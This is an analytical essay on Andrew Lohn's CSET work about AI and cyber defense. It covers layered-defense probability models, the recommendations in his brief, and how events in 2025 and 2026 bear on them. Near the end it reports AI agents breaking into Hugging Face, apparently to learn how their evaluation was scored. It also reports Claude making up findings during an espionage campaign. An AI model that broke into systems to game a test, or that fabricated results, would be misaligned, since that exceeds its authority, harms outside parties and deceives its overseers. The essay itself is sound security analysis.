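Lohn also modeled defensive layers that only slow intruders down, giving defenders time to detect them. An intruder gets through n such layers unseen with probability e^(−λτn), where λ is the rate at which defenders detect intruders and τ is the time needed to get past one layer. If AI speeds up both sides equally, λτ stays the same and defenders are worse off only because there are more attacks. In this model, defenders can handle many more attacks far more easily than they can handle falling behind in speed. With λτ equal to 1, twenty layers hold the chance of a breach to about 0.2 percent against a million attacks. If attackers become twice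 as fast and defenders don't, λτ falls to a half and a breach is nearly certain.

### Attackers that learn

An intelligent attacker can learn from failure, which is worse for defenders than independent attempts. If each layer stopped the attacker only once, the attacker would need about 40 attempts to get through twenty layers.

Lohn's more realistic version has 15 layers. An attacker needs an average of 20 attempts to break each layer, which then stays broken for that attacker. Each failed attempt has a 5 percent chance of being detected, and if defenders detect an attacker, they repair every layer. An attacker fails about 285 times before getting through all 15 layers, and the chance that all of those failures go undetected is 0.95²⁸⁵, or about one in two million. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance of any breach is below 5 percent. Doubling the detection rate to 10 percent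 cuts the chance of any breach to about one in 100 million. Halving the rate to 2.5 percent makes a breach nearly certain, with more than 70 of the 100,000 attackers expected to get in.

These numbers are too favorable to the defender because Lohn's formula gives every attacker the average number of failures. Real attackers would vary, and those who break layers quickly have the best chance of staying hidden. If the number of failures varies at random, as Lohn's own description implies, the chance of passing one layer unseen is p/[1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)], where p is now the chance that an attempt breaks the layer and d is the chance of detection. With his figures, this chance is 51 percent, compared with 38 percent under his formula.

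Over 15 layers, this seemingly small gap makes each attacker about a hundred times as likely to succeed and raises the chance of at least one breach from under 5 percent to about 99 percent. The defender would need 22 layers to bring it back below 5 percent. Doubling detection would still cut the chance of a breach to about 1 percent, but that is far above 10⁻⁸. Lohn's general point that a few more layers offset many more attackers still holds, but his example of 15 layers doesn't.

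He also assumed that attackers don't share what they learn, because sharing widely could tip off defenders. This is reasonable for rival criminal groups but less so for thousands of AI agents under one operator, which could pool their lessons privately. Defenders would then depend even more on noticing the first few agents that fail and repairing everything they had broken. But Lohn left out an effect that helps defenders. A patch or password change made in response to one attacker also stops others relying on the same weakness.

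### When layers share a weakness

All of these results assume that the layers fail independently. In practice, they may run on the same operating system, come from the same supplier or be controlled through the same administrator account, so that one flaw lets an attacker through all of them.

To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a flaw common to every layer. The probability that at least one of a million attempts succeeds would then be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹·⁰⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, however many layers there are. In the earlier example of 21,000 attempts against a twenty-layer target, such a flaw would raise the chance of a breach from 0.1 percent to about 2.2 percent, and another ten layers would hardly reduce it.

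AI could make shared weaknesses more common through the repeated coding mistakes that Lohn warns about, and also through defenders' reliance on a single model. If one AI model writes the firewall rules, reviews the alerts and manages passwords, an attacker who knows how to fool it may get past all three layers. Buying different products from different suppliers could therefore protect a defender better than adding another layer of the same kind.

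### Did Lohn change his mind?

In December 2025, Lohn published the op-ed *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* in *The National Interest*. It followed an espionage campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude against more than 30 organizations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*. According to CSET's summary, Lohn warns that core defenses such as defense in depth may break down against adaptive attackers at large scale.

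This seems to contradict "promising", and it could mean Lohn had lost confidence in layers. It could also be a warning about the layers organizations have today, which may be too few, too similar or too poor at detecting intruders to meet the conditions in his model. Both statements are consistent with the model, in which halving the detection rate can turn a breach from very unlikely to almost certain.

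His later work gives some support to the second reading. In May 2026, five months after the op-ed, Lohn (2026) released a new version of *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* for a workshop on the economics of information security. He kept the 15-layer example and the conclusion that layered defenses have "some prospect of holding" against large numbers of independent attacks.

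## What did the report tell defenders to do, and how have its expectations fared?

In the CSET brief, Lohn makes nine recommendations, mostly for research funders, AI developers, system designers and the officials who buy government systems. Each is meant to prevent a particular way that defenders could fall behind attackers.

| Recommendation | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Reward reliability over originality | AI becomes good at inventive attacks but stays too error-prone for routine defense |
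| Fund provable security | AI finds new flaws or attack methods faster than defenders can respond |
| Fund live patching | Fixes exist, but administrators cannot afford the restarts and downtime |
| Set security and reliability standards for AI systems | Organizations install AI that is less dependable than what it replaces |
| Keep the option of human control | Nobody can run a system by hand after an attack |
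| Assess the risk of giving one AI too much data or control | A single break-in gives an attacker everything |
| Use AI to reduce network connections | Each extra connection offers another way in |
| Build in delays and human approvals | Attackers get the full benefit of AI's speed and scale |
| Practice for AI-caused emergencies | Many new flaws appear at once and nobody knows who may shut down what |

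Lohn doesn't rank the recommendations or estimate their cost. Events since May 2025 have tested only some of them, along with several of his expectations about attackers.

### Can AI fix the flaws it finds?

Lohn made the first recommendation because mistakes hurt defenders more than they hurt attackers. He thinks AI developers get more credit for new abilities than for consistency, and he wants changes in research funding, benchmarks and news coverage to correct this.

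DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest that did reward dependable work. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, seven teams entered AI systems that had to find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that won the $3 million second prize, said that teams scored points for finding flaws, proving they existed and patching them correctly, and that speed and accuracy also counted.

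The organizers had planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. Together, the systems found 54 of them and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A patch took 45 minutes on average. Each successful task, such as a patch or a demonstration of a flaw, cost about $152, which even a small organization could afford. But the seven systems left 27 of the planted flaws unpatched.

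The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the six in C. This is a serious weakness because the major operating systems contain a lot of C. The systems patched three of the Java flaws without first demonstrating them.

The AI Cyber Challenge final showed that by mid-2025 AI could write many correct patches quickly and cheaply, and current models would probably do better. It didn't show that administrators could install those patches without checking them, because a contest score doesn't measure whether a patch will disrupt the other programs a hospital runs. Lohn cares most about that kind of reliability. The teams' systems are also open source, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), so attackers can use the part that finds flaws.

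### Proofs for ordinary software

Security proofs were rare when Lohn recommended funding them, partly because they took experts years to write. Experts had spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of one small operating system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with a company called Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

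The method avoids much of the reliability problem. A separate program checks each proof, so Claude can fail any number of times as long as the checker accepts only correct proofs. The work also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and Claude had to patch some libraries before it could prove anything about them.

The guarantees are narrow, though. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points, the places where test programs feed data into the libraries. They don't cover programs that use a library in some other way. They also apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V chip, while most servers use other chips.

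Within those limits, the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors, which attackers often exploit. They don't establish that a program gives the right answer or rejects unauthorized requests, so an attacker could still steal data from a program that runs without those errors.

Lohn was therefore right that AI could make security proofs much more common. More broadly, he hoped that defenders could build some secure barriers and concentrate on whatever remained. That would require engineers to design whole systems around verified parts, as he recommends, and to prove the properties that matter to each system's owner.

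### Encryption

Lohn's case for provable security also covers encryption, most of which has not been proven secure. In the companion paper, Lohn warned that a sufficiently intelligent AI could break the encryption in use today.

On December 5, 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

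This partly bears out Lohn's warning. A mathematical weakness can reduce the computation an attack needs and still leave far too much to carry it out. Outsiders can't judge how close these results come to a practical attack while the companies withhold the details. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the research didn't break RSA-2048, a standard that banks and other online services use.

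Both companies now plan to switch in the first half of 2027 to the newer US post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. They say the weaknesses don't affect those standards. But the new standards also depend on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard but haven't proved to be. Some encryption has a full proof of secrecy, but the best-known kind, the one-time pad, needs a secret random key as long as the message, which is impractical for most internet traffic.

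Organizations may therefore have to change their encryption more than once. Lohn did not include preparing for this in his nine recommendations, which now looks like a significant omission.

### The PHP emergency

The clearest test of the report's advice on patching and emergencies came in October 2026, with two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites. The flaws, which researchers named PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in.

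AI helped defenders find out how dangerous the flaws in PHP were. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, writes that researchers had noticed several bugs in 2024, but that nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. But the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, said it had found one of the flaws in 2024 and then let the fix stall for months (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*).

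Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, recounts that the security company Calif audited PHP in 2026 under an OpenAI program called Patch the Planet and produced a working exploit. PHP's maintainers learned from this work which old bugs they could no longer ignore, even though people usually think of exploit writing as a skill that serves attackers.

The foundation planned to release its fixes later in October, but news of the flaws leaked on social media on October 20, and it published the fixes the next day. Somebody may have known about the flaws before the leak, because Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out, or about three days before the leak, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

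Lohn suggested that emergency exercises should cover "temporarily disabling critical systems", and many organizations later did take systems offline. 阿利恩 Alion (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell漏洞風暴 BBC多個節目網頁暫時下線*, a Taiwanese report based on BBC coverage, that cybersecurity agencies in several countries urged anyone who couldn't patch in time to consider going offline, and that the Dutch agency took down its own site. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, finished its emergency maintenance by 12:30 a.m. UTC on October 22, according to EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026).

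Live patching, Lohn's remedy for slow updates, would probably have helped less. According to InfoQ, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to check that it had installed. Don Smith of the security firm Sophos told the BBC that PHP can sit unnoticed inside hosting platforms and other companies' products. AI could help find it, since listing the software on a network is one of the routine jobs Lohn expected AI to do.

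More money for the maintainers might have helped too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, the project has one full-time employee, and many services run versions of PHP that nobody supports anymore.

The feared wave of PHP2Shell attacks didn't come. SC Media UK reported some attacks in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, and Whittaker judged that organizations had largely averted mass hacking. Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry overreacted.

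The outcome alone doesn't show whether quick patching and shutdowns left attackers with few easy targets or the flaws were harder to use than people feared. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know what happened to sites that stayed online without the fix. The shutdowns also did some of the harm an attacker might have done, since defenders took their own websites offline for a few hours.

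One round of patching did not end the problem. In November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another PHP flaw had opened the same route into servers.

### What attackers have done with AI

Evidence about attackers is less complete because victims and AI companies disclose only some attacks, and nobody has a full count of the attacks that AI helped prevent. A single case can contradict one of Lohn's expectations, but the known cases can't show whether AI has helped attackers or defenders more overall.

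Lohn expected AI to make attacks more autonomous and to bring in less skilled attackers. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 supports the first expectation. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work against about 30 targets, with people stepping in mainly for important decisions. The attackers got into only a few of the targets, and Claude sometimes exaggerated or made up findings, so unreliable AI held back attackers too.

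The campaign provides little evidence about unskilled newcomers, because the hackers had state backing. It also complicates Lohn's expectation that AI will make attackers harder to identify. These attackers used a commercial service, so Anthropic could study their activity and ban their accounts. Hackers who run a model on their own machines leave no record of that activity with an AI company.

Anthropic was more cautious with Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. It instead gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. This gave some defenders a head start, which was most valuable where they could install fixes before attackers obtained similar AI.

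The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It couldn't tell how much better Mythos was in practice at finding flaws. Lohn's worst case depends on finding flaws, while faster exploitation of known ones mainly hurts organizations that are slow to patch.

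### Who has the AI, and how good is it?

Lohn's three access scenarios have all come about, for different models. Mythos Preview fits controlled access. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, is closer to limited control, since Anthropic released it to the general public in June 2026 but with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro by the Chinese company Moonshot is an example of proliferation. Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, in November 2026. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). That was still above the previous model's 33 percent. People who have downloaded the weights can train the model further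 on whatever they like, and Moonshot can't cut off their access.

In the companion paper, Lohn thought AI would certainly spread but that a few organizations might still keep the most capable systems to themselves. Defenders need to know how long that lead lasts. About seven months passed between the restricted release of Mythos Preview and the publication of Kimi's weights, but one test score doesn't show that Kimi has caught up with Mythos. If the lead is only a few months, programs like Glasswing have to get patches installed quickly, and the PHP episode suggests that installing them is the hard part.

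AI's abilities have also advanced unevenly. AI now seems to discover flaws at Lohn's expert level, at least in some areas. It has helped find serious ones that specialists missed for a decade or more, and the new results in cryptography may go beyond what human experts could have done.

It is harder to judge how close AI is to doing defensive work dependably. Where a computer can check the result, as with Claude's proofs, AI has reached or passed the level Lohn calls "reliable and independent". It may be close to that level in writing patches for some software. None of these cases shows AI reliably deciding, without supervision, whether a fix is safe for a particular hospital or power company. Lohn described similarly uneven progress, although AI now writes far better code than it did in his example.

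### Attackers without a human plan

Lohn's six types of attacker are all human. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently trying to learn how the evaluation they were taking was scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hugging Face detected them quickly, which supports Lohn's argument that defenders benefit from being able to watch their own networks.

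The closest match in the companion paper is the well-meaning insider who causes damage by mistake, but these agents came from outside and chose to break in. Much of Lohn's reasoning about strategy assumes an attacker who may fear retaliation, save good tools for later or give up when the rewards shrink. A government can threaten to punish a rival state for an attack, but the threat does little to deter attacks that nobody in that state ordered.

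Lohn recommends standards for AI systems and a way for people to take over from them, mainly to protect the organizations that use AI. His recommendations have the same gap, because he doesn't ask AI developers to protect everyone else from agents that escape during a test.
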